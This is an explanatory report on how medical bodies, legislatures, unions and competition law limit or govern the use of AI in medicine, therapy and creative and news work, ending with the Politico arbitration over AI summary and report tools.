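Doctors may use AI to help them diagnose, prescribe and write notes, but they are responsible for what they do with its output. Much the same principle applies to lawyers, who have more control over their tools. In nearly every US state only lawyers may own a law firm, so whoever buys its software holds a licence that they could lose, while the managers who choose a hospital's software may never have held a medical licence.

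Medical associations, such as the American Medical Association (AMA), advise doctors and lobby governments, while US state medical boards and Britain's General Medical Council (GMC) control who may practise. None of these bodies approves AI products. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve software that counts as a medical device. Hospitals then choose what to buy, and insurers choose the programs that help them decide whether to pay for treatment.

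Suppose a hospital installs a program that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A medical board can discipline a doctor who carelessly ignores a warning, but it has no say over whether the hospital bought a good program or gave doctors so many patients that they had no time to consider the warnings. A nurses' contract with a staffing ratio can limit how many patients the hospital assigns to each nurse, because the hospital signs it.

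### The American boards' guidance

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) adopted guidance on AI titled *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The guidance is not binding, but the 71 boards the federation represents do have authority over doctors, according to JD Supra, a publisher of legal commentary. Under the guidance, the boards regulate doctors, not tools, and a doctor who uses AI is responsible for any resulting harm.

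A doctor who follows an AI recommendation must be able to give a reason for doing so. Following it blindly may fall below the standard of care (what a competent doctor would do), "no matter how positive the outcome may be". A doctor who does not follow the recommendation should write down why and be ready to defend the choice if the patient does badly. The federation says the reason should generally be that following the AI would not have met the standard of care.

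These duties probably encourage doctors to agree with the software. A busy doctor who disagrees has to write a justification that a lawyer may later read, while a doctor who agrees only has to be able to give one if asked. The hospital's choice of software can therefore influence treatment even though the doctor formally makes every decision.

The federation also expects doctors to tell patients when and how they use AI, and to get consent before using it in a patient's care. This is stricter than the American Bar Association's advice, which doesn't require lawyers to disclose every use. Doctors must also check AI-written notes. This duty could matter more than it seems, because inadequate records were the basis for 6% of the boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019, before AI note-taking was common.

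Some programs are too complex for anyone to trace how they reached a recommendation. The federation does not want to forbid them, because they may still help patients. It asks the doctor for "a reasonable interpretation" of how the program arrived at its output, though that interpretation may amount to a plausible guess.

Hospitals and insurers that select AI tools should train doctors to use them, show doctors how well each tool performs, and review the tools regularly. The boards cannot enforce any of this. As Law360 noted, doctors remain responsible even when the hospital supplies the AI. A board could therefore discipline a doctor for relying on a program whose error rate the hospital never disclosed.

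This arrangement is defensible because the doctor is often the last person who can prevent the harm, and if a hospital's choice of software excused the doctor, the board would have nobody to hold responsible. But disciplining the doctor gives the hospital little reason to buy a better program. Lawsuits may give it more reason, since patients can sue hospitals as well as doctors.

The guidance assumes that a doctor is involved. In May 2026 the federation set up a group to study AI that works with little or no supervision by a doctor, including services sold directly to patients. According to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), the group will draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards. In 2024 the federation advised boards to check how their states define the "practice of medicine", because a board may have no power over software that practises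 medicine.

### Britain, New Zealand and the World Medical Association

The General Medical Council sets professional standards for every doctor in the UK, and for physician associates and anaesthesia associates, who work under doctors' supervision. Its advice page, *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, explains how those standards apply to AI. Doctors are responsible for the decisions they make when using it. They should discuss its use with patients, including the alternatives and uncertainties, and they must report incidents in which software endangers someone or could have.

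The GMC divides responsibility more evenly than the American federation does. It expects the people who created, tested or updated a system, "whether developers, employers or doctors", to stay responsible for that work once the system is in use. But it can enforce this only against the people it regulates, so it might hold a doctor who helped design a faulty program to account, but not the software company. The advice doesn't specify how closely a doctor must check an AI recommendation, leaving that to professional judgement.

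The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) is a little more definite. It says doctors should check the accuracy of AI output "as far as is reasonably practicable" and confirm that it suits the individual patient. Some such qualification is hard to avoid, because a doctor can't repeat every calculation behind an AI reading of a scan.

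The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, takes the strictest position on paper. In October 2025 it replaced a 2019 statement with one based on the "physician-in-the-loop" principle. Under this principle, a licensed physician should review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, "before they shape clinical care" (WMA, 2025). Review by a nurse or a technician would not be enough. Yet the WMA also accepts in the preamble that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently as long as a human is accountable. A hospital could cite that sentence to defend a system that the principle seems to rule out.

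The WMA statement binds no individual doctor unless a national regulator or association adopts it, but it covers several matters that the other texts barely mention. It recommends that nobody make the use of AI a condition of a doctor's licence or payment, and that patients be able to ask for an assessment by humans alone, where feasible. It also recommends that employers not use data that AI collects about doctors, such as keystrokes and prescribing patterns, to punish them or set unrealistic quotas. Several unions have bargained for similar limits on employers' use of data, and a union can take a breach to arbitration, whereas the WMA cannot enforce its statement.

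The WMA wants developers, hospitals and doctors to share liability in proportion to their roles. It also says that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the doctor. These positions are compatible if liability is about who pays compensation and final responsibility is about who makes the decision, but the WMA doesn't make this distinction explicit in its statement.

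### The American Medical Association

The AMA calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it should assist doctors, not replace them. Its core policy under that name dates from 2018, and AMA (2026), a resolution for the association's annual meeting, reprints it. Another AMA policy, from 2019, is that whoever mandates the use of an AI system should be liable for harm that doctors can't prevent because of the mandate. Such a rule would give hospital managers a reason to choose AI systems carefully, but the AMA can't impose it on them.

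In June 2026 the association's delegates decided that it should lobby for laws on AI that acts wholly or partly on its own. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) lists the conditions they want: such tools must work as part of a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician", and auditable data must show that they are safe and effective.

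The AMA's delegates were tougher on insurers than on doctors. They want insurers to disclose the clinical logic, evidence and software version behind each denial, and to have their tools audited at least once a year and whenever the model changes materially. For doctors who use AI to write medical records, the new policy "highly" recommends training. Part of the difference is reasonable, because a doctor can correct a bad note, while a patient may never learn why an insurer's program rejected a claim. But the AMA represents doctors, and its delegates placed the heaviest demands on the companies that refuse to pay them.

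The delegates also asked for a study of proposals to license AI systems that perform clinical work. By November the association had adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, according to AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* The FDA has been considering a different approach. In August it published a discussion paper on evaluating medical devices that use generative AI in much the same way as physicians, according to Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. A regulator could then withdraw a failing program from every hospital at once, which no medical board can do today.

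### How the principle became law

None of these texts binds an insurer or a software company. To reach them, professional bodies have gone to state legislatures.

The California Medical Association sponsored Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect on January 1, 2025. When an insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary, AI may not deny, delay or modify the care. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do that, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the requesting doctor's recommendation. California already barred unqualified individuals from making these denials, but software is not an individual, so the earlier rule may not have covered it. Insurers may still use AI to approve care or to flag requests for human review.

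The law may also stop insurers from competing to cut costs by automating refusals. An insurer that pays doctors to consider each refusal has higher costs than one that uses software alone, and might feel pressure to automate as well. SB 1120 imposes the cost of using doctors on every insurer California regulates. But many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. Federal law largely shields these plans from state insurance rules, and they cover more than six in ten American workers who have health insurance through an employer.

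A human signature alone also guarantees little. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of a program that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. Cigna replied that the program was simple sorting software and did not deny anyone care, because the claims were checked after treatment. A doctor who worked at that speed under SB 1120 could hardly have considered the patient's history, but a regulator would need the insurer's records to show it.

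Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law on AI therapy, backed by the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers. A licensed professional must provide any therapy offered to the public in the state, whether through AI or otherwise. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect clients' emotions or make treatment decisions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

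This Illinois law is one of the few professional rules that forbid a use of AI outright. It applies to both therapists and the companies that compete with them, so a therapist who obeys it doesn't lose clients to a legal AI therapist in the same state. The maker of Ash, an AI therapy app, stopped offering it to people in Illinois and complained that the law doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots. The complaint is partly fair, because someone in distress can still open ChatGPT, which is not sold as therapy and may be less carefully designed to help them.

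Neither law appears to have led to a published penalty so far. Ash's withdrawal shows that a law can change behaviour without one, at least when the product is easy to identify. An insurer's internal software is much harder for outsiders to see.

Legislation can also weaken a profession's control, because a medical board has only the authority that the state gives it. Utah's office of AI policy can relax state rules for companies testing new products, and it is running a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions. The state's medical licensing board called for the pilot to be suspended, but the office went ahead. In a July 2026 letter, published by Public Citizen as *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, eleven organisations asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to urge boards across the country to oppose such systems until somebody has reviewed their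 safety and legality.

### What happens to patients

Patients may die if doctors hold back from using an AI tool that works, whereas limits on writers' use of AI mostly cost their customers money. Supporters of any rule that keeps humans in charge of medical decisions therefore have to show whether patients do better under it.

The largest trial of AI in breast cancer screening took place in Sweden and involved about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in The Lancet in January 2026.

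| | AI with one or two radiologists | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had no more false alarms than the other group, and interim results had shown that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. But the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% probably overstates the benefit to patients. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer turned up between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the additional cancers would have appeared years later, when treatment might have been harder. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, in which case those women had treatment they didn't need. The trial was not designed to show whether fewer women died.

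Even so, the trial is strong evidence against requiring two doctors to read every scan, since that would have nearly doubled the work and found fewer cancers. It doesn't support removing doctors altogether, because a radiologist read every mammogram and doctors decided which women to call back. Taken literally, the WMA's principle would be hard to apply even here, because the program's score determined how many radiologists would read a scan and so affected care before any physician had reviewed the score.

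A Polish study published in 2025 raises the possibility that doctors get worse at working without AI once they are used to it. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Four centres introduced a program that highlights possible growths on the screen, and after that the date of each examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program was introduced and the three months after.

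Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, because the researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The centres also did about 74% more examinations in the later period (1,382, including 734 with AI), so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. A loss of skill could explain part of that if the program only partly made up for it, but so could a change in the patients. Three months is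 also a short time for an expert to lose a skill.

If the effect is real, it weakens the case for relying on a human decision as a safeguard, because using the program makes doctors worse at catching its mistakes. The WMA recommends that hospitals provide refresher training and periodic practice. The FSMB warns of "skill degradation" but doesn't tell boards to test for it. Requiring doctors to work regularly with the AI switched off would be more useful than requiring another signature, although patients in those sessions might get worse care if the program helps.

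### Should a doctor always have the last word?

A doctor's review helps when it corrects more errors than it introduces. Suppose a program finds 90 of 100 cancers. A doctor who reviews its work spots 4 of the 10 it missed, but wrongly dismisses 5 of the 90 it found. Together they find 89, one fewer than the program alone. If the doctor dismissed only 2, they would find 92. As programs improve, doctors have fewer misses to spot and more correct findings to dismiss, so a review that once helped patients can start to harm them.

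An experiment by Goh and colleagues in 2024 gave some support to this worry. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, a model now long out of date. Doctors with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Written cases leave out much of a doctor's job, such as noticing that a patient is hiding something, but the doctors evidently gained little from advice that was better than their own judgment.

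In August 2026 an opinion piece in JAMA, the AMA's journal, argued that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House adviser, and his co-authors wrote that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatments. They expect AI that outperforms doctors without their help to be ready for some medical work by 2030. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied in Owens's report that medicine is "an art" and involves more than performing diagnostic tests. He also asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI model to treat them in an emergency room.

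Those replies don't address the claim about outcomes. A patient may prefer a doctor and still be more likely to survive with the software. Better arguments for keeping the doctor are that medical AI has mostly been tested on narrow tasks, that one faulty update could harm patients in thousands of hospitals at once, and that a patient needs someone to hold responsible. These arguments are strong for emergency care but weak for renewing a prescription the patient has taken safely for ten years.

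A fixed rule can also keep patients from getting a treatment that helps. In a 2025 trial of 210 adults, people who used Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College, reported an average fall of 51% in symptoms of depression, a much larger improvement than people on a waiting list reported. Staff monitored the conversations, and the trial didn't compare the chatbot with a human therapist. But many people can't find or afford a therapist and so, like those on the waiting list, go without one. In Illinois, no company may offer them such a chatbot as therapy, even if later trials confirm that it works.

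## When may workers or professions lawfully limit AI together?

If the hundred writers in the invented example were self-employed and promised one another not to use AI, their agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and antitrust law treats each self-employed writer as a business. When competing businesses agree to limit their use of a technology, they may keep output down and prices up, as a cartel does.

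In 1969 the US government settled a case against the big American car makers, which it had accused of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies admitted nothing, but promised not to restrain one another's work on such devices. Unlike their alleged pact, which would have left the public with dirtier air, a pact to hold back AI might do the public some good. That difference would help the writers less than they might expect, because antitrust courts mainly ask how an agreement affects competition.

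A studio that promised its rivals not to use synthetic performers would run the same risk. But it can join those rivals in a contract with SAG-AFTRA that limits the use of such performers, because US law exempts unions and collective bargaining from much of antitrust law.

### The exemption for unions

Congress created part of the antitrust exemption by statute. In the Clayton Act of 1914 it declared that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity", and in the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932 it stopped federal courts from forbidding most peaceful strikes. Workers can therefore organise and strike for limits on AI. But a union can become liable if it combines with a non-labour group, as the antitrust law firm Bona Law points out. Employers are such a group, so these statutes alone would leave a union's contract with them open to antitrust challenge. The courts therefore created a second exemption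 for agreements that unions and employers reach through bargaining.

*Brown v. Pro Football* (1996) extended this second exemption to employers who act together after talks fail. American football teams were negotiating with the players' union over pay for new squads of reserve players. When the talks reached an impasse, the teams agreed among themselves to pay each reserve player a fixed $1,000 a week, and the players sued. The Justice Department (1995) supported the players in its brief, arguing that the exemption ends once bargaining reaches an impasse and the employers impose their terms. The trial court had taken a similar view, according to another Justice Department document.

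The Supreme Court sided with the teams. The title of Webb (1997), in *Labor Law*, summarizes the rule that employers who bargain together may jointly impose their last good-faith wage offer after an impasse. The Court stressed that the teams' conduct grew out of lawful bargaining, concerned a subject they had to bargain over, and affected only the parties to the talks. The ruling helps employers at least as much as workers. If actors and studios reached an impasse over AI in 2030, the studios could probably impose their final offer together, and the actors would have to strike rather than bring an antitrust suit.

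The exemption does not cover a union that helps employers shut out their competitors. In New York, Local 3 of the electrical workers' union won contracts under which the city's contractors bought equipment only from local manufacturers that employed its members, and those manufacturers sold only to contractors that also employed them. Outside manufacturers lost the New York market, and prices in the city rose. In *Allen Bradley v. Local 3* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the union had broken the Sherman Act by joining with businesses in this scheme, although it could lawfully have pursued many of the same aims alone.

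A later case, *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), matters more for AI contracts. Under that ruling, a union may ask every employer for the same terms, but it may not promise one group of employers that it will impose those terms on their rivals. A studio that accepts a costly limit on AI would want such a promise. SAG-AFTRA can ask a small film company to accept the studios' AI terms, but it could lose its antitrust exemption if it had promised the studios that it would impose them.

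### When must an employer bargain over AI?

The National Labor Relations Act requires an employer to bargain with its workers' union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". It's less clear whether this duty covers a decision to replace workers with software.

The company Fibreboard replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees to save money. The U.S. Supreme Court (1964) held that the company should have bargained first, because the new workers were to do "the same work under similar conditions of employment". The Court also upheld an order to reinstate the original workers with back pay.

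Seventeen years later, the U.S. Supreme Court gave employers more freedom in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981). The company cleaned a nursing home. After a dispute with the home over the company's management fee, it ended the contract and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The Court decided that the company did not have to bargain over closing part of its business for purely economic reasons. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB*, Scribner (1982) describes the test as weighing the employer's need for freedom to manage against the benefit to labour relations and bargaining.

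Suppose a newspaper dismisses ten copy editors and has AI check the same articles. The work continues and the paper saves ten salaries, so the case looks like *Fibreboard*. If the paper instead closes its print edition and launches an app that answers readers' questions, it has changed its business, and *First National Maintenance* probably applies. Many real decisions will fall between these two, because an employer can sincerely want both a better product and a smaller payroll. The union's argument seems stronger whenever the old work continues, since the cleaning company in *First National Maintenance* wasn't replacing its cleaners.

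Even an employer that is free to make the decision must usually bargain over its effects, such as severance pay. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, found that Forepeak Steel had the right to close down entirely but broke the law by not bargaining over what happened to its workers. Unions have little leverage in effects bargaining because the jobs are already gone.

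The board does not appear to have ruled on layoffs caused by AI. A related case could have come from the AI Darth Vader voice in Fortnite. In its *Charge Against Employer* (2025), SAG-AFTRA accused Llama Productions, a subsidiary of Fortnite maker Epic Games, of failing to bargain in good faith. But the union had reportedly dropped the charge by the end of July, soon after members ratified the video game contract, according to Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice*.

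In September 2025, an NLRB administrative judge found that InfraSource, a construction company, had broken the law by putting surveillance cameras in its vehicles without bargaining (Bloomberg Law, *Company Must Bargain Over Security Cameras, NLRB Judge Says*, 2025). The same reasoning would presumably apply if AI analysed the footage.

### A dispute over old contract language

A less noticeable legal question, which may affect more workers, is whether an existing contract already lets an employer introduce AI without bargaining. Most union contracts contain a management-rights clause, which lists decisions the employer can make alone. Suppose a clause written in 2015 lets a hospital "introduce new equipment and methods", and the hospital now wants AI to score its nurses' performance. Whether it must bargain depends on how the board reads those words.

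The board's *Endurance Environmental Solutions* decision of December 2024 lets an employer act alone only on matters where the union has clearly and unmistakably given up its right to bargain (OnLabor, 2024). A general phrase about equipment probably wouldn't be enough. The hospital would have a much better chance under the previous standard, called "contract coverage", which required only that the contract's language cover the change.

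The board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants to restore the older standard. She also plans to challenge two decisions that limit employers' freedom to make changes before they finish bargaining (Carey, 2026, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*). For now, regional offices must apply existing law. But Republicans hold a 3–1 majority on the board, so it may have the votes to change that law, according to Maynard Nexsen's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Roadmap for Reversing Biden-Era Labor Decisions* (2026).

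Marvin Kaplan, a former chair of the board who now advises employers, says in Jackson Lewis' *When AI Sets the Bargaining Table* (2026) that most of the contracts he has seen have no specific language on AI. Employers rely on general clauses instead, which Kaplan warns against under the present standard. If the board adopts the contract coverage standard, many unions could lose their right to bargain over AI because of general clauses they accepted years before ChatGPT existed. A union with an explicit notice-and-bargain clause would be safer, because the contract itself would give it that right.

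The government has offered little guidance on AI itself. In February 2025, the NLRB's acting general counsel withdrew a 2022 memo on electronic monitoring and management by algorithm. As of February 2026, the NLRB's *General Counsel Memos* listed no replacement, and Carey's August memo doesn't mention AI.

### Can a union stop an employer from buying AI work?

A studio whose union contract bars it from generating scripts with AI could buy AI-generated scripts from another company. A union would like to prevent that, but in 1959 Congress banned contracts in which an employer agrees to stop dealing with another business. The courts still let unions preserve their members' own work, as long as the unions don't use the contract to pressure outside firms.

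The Supreme Court applied this rule in *National Woodwork Manufacturers Association v. NLRB* (1967). Philadelphia carpenters had a contract that let them refuse to hang doors that a factory had already cut to fit, and they refused to hang a delivery of them. The Court found the clause lawful by five votes to four, because the carpenters wanted to keep cutting work that they had traditionally done on site. The clause would have been unlawful if they had been trying to influence how the factory treated its own workers.

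Shipping containers raised a harder problem, because the machine had changed the job. Dockworkers used to load cargo piece by piece at the pier, but workers inland could now pack a container before it reached the port. The dockworkers' union won a rule that reserved for its members the loading and unloading of certain containers that other workers would have handled within 50 miles of the port. The labour board thought they were taking work from truckers and warehouse staff. In 1980 the Supreme Court told the board to look at what the dockworkers had done before containers arrived. It also said that the employer must have the power to assign the disputed work. In 1985 the Court upheld the container rules. (The federal shipping regulator later struck them down under shipping law, since a clause that satisfies labour law can still break other laws.)

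These cases suggest how courts might treat clauses on scripts and performances:

| The employer promises not to | Likely result |
|---|---|
| generate scripts for its own films | Lawful, since its writers would otherwise do the work |
| buy an AI-made script in place of one its writers would have written | Probably lawful, like the clause on factory-cut doors |
| deal with any supplier that uses AI anywhere in its business | Probably unlawful, since the target is the supplier |
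| license finished films with synthetic performers from companies outside the contract | Probably unlawful, since it never had those roles to fill |

The second promise would also bind a studio that wanted to buy a synthetic performance for a role in its own film. The container cases help the union, which could argue that its members had always played such roles and that AI had only changed how someone else could fill them. The studio might reply that a character no human could play is new work.

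The last row leaves room for a lot of leakage. A streaming service could stop using synthetic performers in its own productions but still fill its catalogue with films from companies that rely on them almost entirely.

Unions can also come into conflict with each other. If film editors and effects artists both claim the job of operating a video generator, the labour board may have to decide which group gets the work. The full federal appeals court for the western states has held that a union cannot then use a work-preservation argument to defy the board's decision, according to Littler's *Two Unions Claim the Same Work*.

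### Professions have less shelter

Antitrust law applies to learned professions, including law. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), a couple buying a house could not find a lawyer who would examine the title for less than the fee on a county bar association's schedule. The Supreme Court held that the schedule was illegal price-fixing. The state bar's support did not make it lawful, because the state itself had not required lawyers to follow it.

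Three years later, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap bids would lead to careless and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. By the same logic, an association of architects could not defend a ban on AI by showing that competition pushes its members to use AI carelessly.

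The professional rules adopted so far on AI carry much less legal risk. A duty to check citations sets a standard of quality and leaves lawyers free to compete on speed, price and choice of tools. An association would run a much greater legal risk if it expelled members for any use of AI, or told them to keep their fees up when AI made the work faster.

A licensing regulator has a stronger defence, because antitrust law generally doesn't apply to a state's own decisions. But practising members of the profession often run these bodies. Most members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists, and the board sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, a service that dentists also sold. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that such a board is immune only if the state actively supervises it. A committee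 of practising lawyers could face the same challenge if it used the bans on unauthorized practice to order a legal chatbot off the market.

Active supervision requires an official who does not compete in the market to review the substance of a decision and have the power to veto or change it. Having that power is not enough if the official never looks at the decision. This requirement weakens a profession's control over its own rules, but it means that someone with no fees at stake reviews the profession's decisions about its competitors.

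When a state's supreme court makes rules for lawyers, no other body needs to supervise it. If California's Supreme Court adopts the proposed AI amendments, they should therefore be safe from antitrust challenges. Professions may also lobby for laws imposing restrictions that would be illegal as private agreements. The California Medical Association lawfully sponsored the act on insurers' use of AI, but an agreement among doctors to boycott insurers that automate refusals could well have been illegal.

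### Freelancers

Screenwriters move from job to job like freelancers, but the law treats them as employees when a studio hires them to write. The studio directs the work and usually owns the copyright. A novelist normally writes the book first, keeps the copyright and licenses it to a publisher, which makes the novelist an independent business. Illustrators who work on commission are often in the same position. Keeping the copyright gives authors more control over their work, but as independent businesses they don't have the right to bargain together.

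In *Ring v. Spina* (1945), a federal appeals court doubted that the labour exemption protected the Dramatists Guild's standard contract for playwrights, who keep their copyrights. Lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C. refused new cases until the city raised their fees. Many people thought the fees were too low, but the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the lawyers had fixed prices.

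An association of authors can still publish a model contract that bars AI training, lobby for legislation and support lawsuits. Each author can also refuse to sign a contract that doesn't bar AI training. But if the association organises its members to refuse together, it risks an antitrust case. The law therefore stops authors from making a binding agreement that could solve their collective action problem.

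The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Puerto Rico and part of New England, took a more generous view in 2022. It held that Puerto Rican jockeys could strike for higher pay even if they were independent contractors, because they were selling their labour. An illustrator paid by the day might be able to use that argument, but it would be harder for a novelist who licenses a finished book.

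The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* calls on Congress to pass the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill that would treat more freelancers as employees for bargaining purposes and lift the ban on union pressure against outside firms. A commissioned illustrator might gain from the bill, but many novelists would probably still count as businesses.

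### Europe

European competition law also exempts collective agreements between employers and workers, as the EU's Court of Justice held in the *Albany* case in 1999. Some countries can extend these agreements to a whole industry, as France's labour minister can. An extension could raise coverage above a threshold like the 60% in the invented example, at least among a country's employers, but it would not bind foreign sellers or most freelancers.

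American law has no general equivalent. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, published in November 2026, proposes industry-wide bargaining and public boards that would set standards for AI at work. Such a board could bind companies without unions, and the state's involvement should reduce the antitrust risk.

The EU has also made it easier for some freelancers to bargain together. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that self-employed musicians who stood in for members of Dutch orchestras counted as businesses, unless their independence was only nominal. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines soften that rule for freelancers who have no employees. They may bargain together if, for instance, they earn at least half their work income from one client or work side by side with the client's employees. The Commission also said it would not act against collective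 agreements between such freelancers and a client with at least ten staff or annual turnover above €2 million. These rules may not help an illustrator with many small clients. The guidelines also don't require publishers to negotiate, and they don't bind national courts.

Europe also gives workers rights at work. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points to provisions on consultation, bargaining and fair working conditions in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but notes that the Charter doesn't make every private business decision grounds for a direct legal claim. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) explains that data protection law already governs managers' use of AI, and that the EU is adding rules specifically for this use.

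German works councils have one of the strongest powers to limit AI. An employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, a category that includes much office software. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system can also call in an expert at the employer's expense. The council cannot block AI merely because it may eliminate jobs, though it can negotiate compensation when a larger company makes major changes.

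In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts in a web browser. The court refused because the employer could not see what staff typed and so could not use the program to monitor them. The council's legal power did not extend to AI that employees chose to use themselves.

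## How are the limits enforced?

A union that thinks an employer has broken its contract files a grievance, which is a formal complaint, and the two sides try to settle it. If they fail, most American union contracts let the union take the dispute to grievance arbitration, where a private judge hears evidence and issues a ruling that binds both sides. Courts rarely overturn these rulings. According to Bloomberg Law's *Key principles and strategies*, some contracts allow arbitration of almost any workplace dispute, while others cover only disputes over how to interpret or apply the contract. Neither kind allows arbitration of a demand to change the contract's terms, so a union can use the process to enforce an AI clause it already has but not to add one.

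### The Politico case

Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first contract in 2024, which included the 60-day notice clause and the human oversight requirement. That August, Politico ran AI-generated summaries of the Democratic National Convention on its homepage. Editorial staff heard about the feature an hour before it launched, according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Rushed Adoption Of Half-Cooked ‘AI’ Continues To Go Terribly*, which draws on reporting by Brian Merchant. One summary misspelled the name of Kamala Harris's mother, and Politico took it down without publishing a correction.

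The breach was visible on Politico's homepage, so nobody had to investigate to find it. The PEN Guild, the union for Politico's journalists, filed its first grievance the same month. Politico used the feature again during the vice-presidential debate in October.

The second product, Report Builder, let subscribers to the expensive Politico Pro service generate policy reports from Politico's archive. The union probably challenged it in the spring of 2025. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* dates the grievances over both products to August 2024, but that cannot be right for Report Builder. Semafor's *Politico’s wonky Pro service to roll out new AI tool* (2024) announced it on September 29 as a forthcoming product, and it went live the following March, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025). The August grievance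 must have been about the convention summaries.

| Date | Live summaries | Report Builder |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Politico uses them at the convention; the union files a grievance | |
| September 29, 2024 | | Politico announces it |
| October 1, 2024 | Politico uses them at the debate | |
| March 2025 | | Politico launches it |
| July 11, 2025 | Arbitration hearing | Arbitration hearing |
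| November 26, 2025 | Arbitrator rules for the union | Arbitrator rules for the union |
| May 2026 | Politico agrees not to revive them | Politico agrees to shut it down |

Journalists tested Report Builder and taped the results to a wall in the newsroom. *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025) describes a trick question about what two nonexistent groups, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers", were lobbying Congress for. The tool wrote that the basket weavers were worried about data privacy. A fairer test was a question about the effects of President Biden's oil policies. The union's chair, Ariel Wittenberg, told Merchant that every policy in the resulting report was one of Trump's, and that the report cited real articles by Politico's journalists.

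### Politico's defence

Union members told Reiber for *AI in Court* (2025), an article published by the Boston branch of the Democratic Socialists of America, that Politico had dismissed the convention summaries as "just transcripts". The company reasoned that the feature did not affect reporters' jobs because reporters don't transcribe. Politico told Tani that Report Builder was a beta test of the feature its subscribers had requested most. Its managers had compared the tool to a search engine.

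At the hearing, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz argued that Report Builder was "outside the newsroom". In his view, the newsroom's standards did not apply because product and engineering teams had built the tool and no editor reviewed its reports, according to Roush (2025) in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*. MediaPost's *AI Fail* reports that when Schatz was shown some of the tool's faulty output, he said, "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article".

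The contract's wording partly supported this defence. The oversight clause covers AI that helps with "newsgathering", and a lobbyist who generates a report is not gathering news. But the clause counts the "organization" of information as newsgathering, and Report Builder did roughly that with the archive. Politico had also used the newsroom's reputation to market the product. In MediaPost's *Politico Unveils Policy Intelligence Tools For Professionals*, an executive praised the combination of generative AI with "our unmatched policy expertise".

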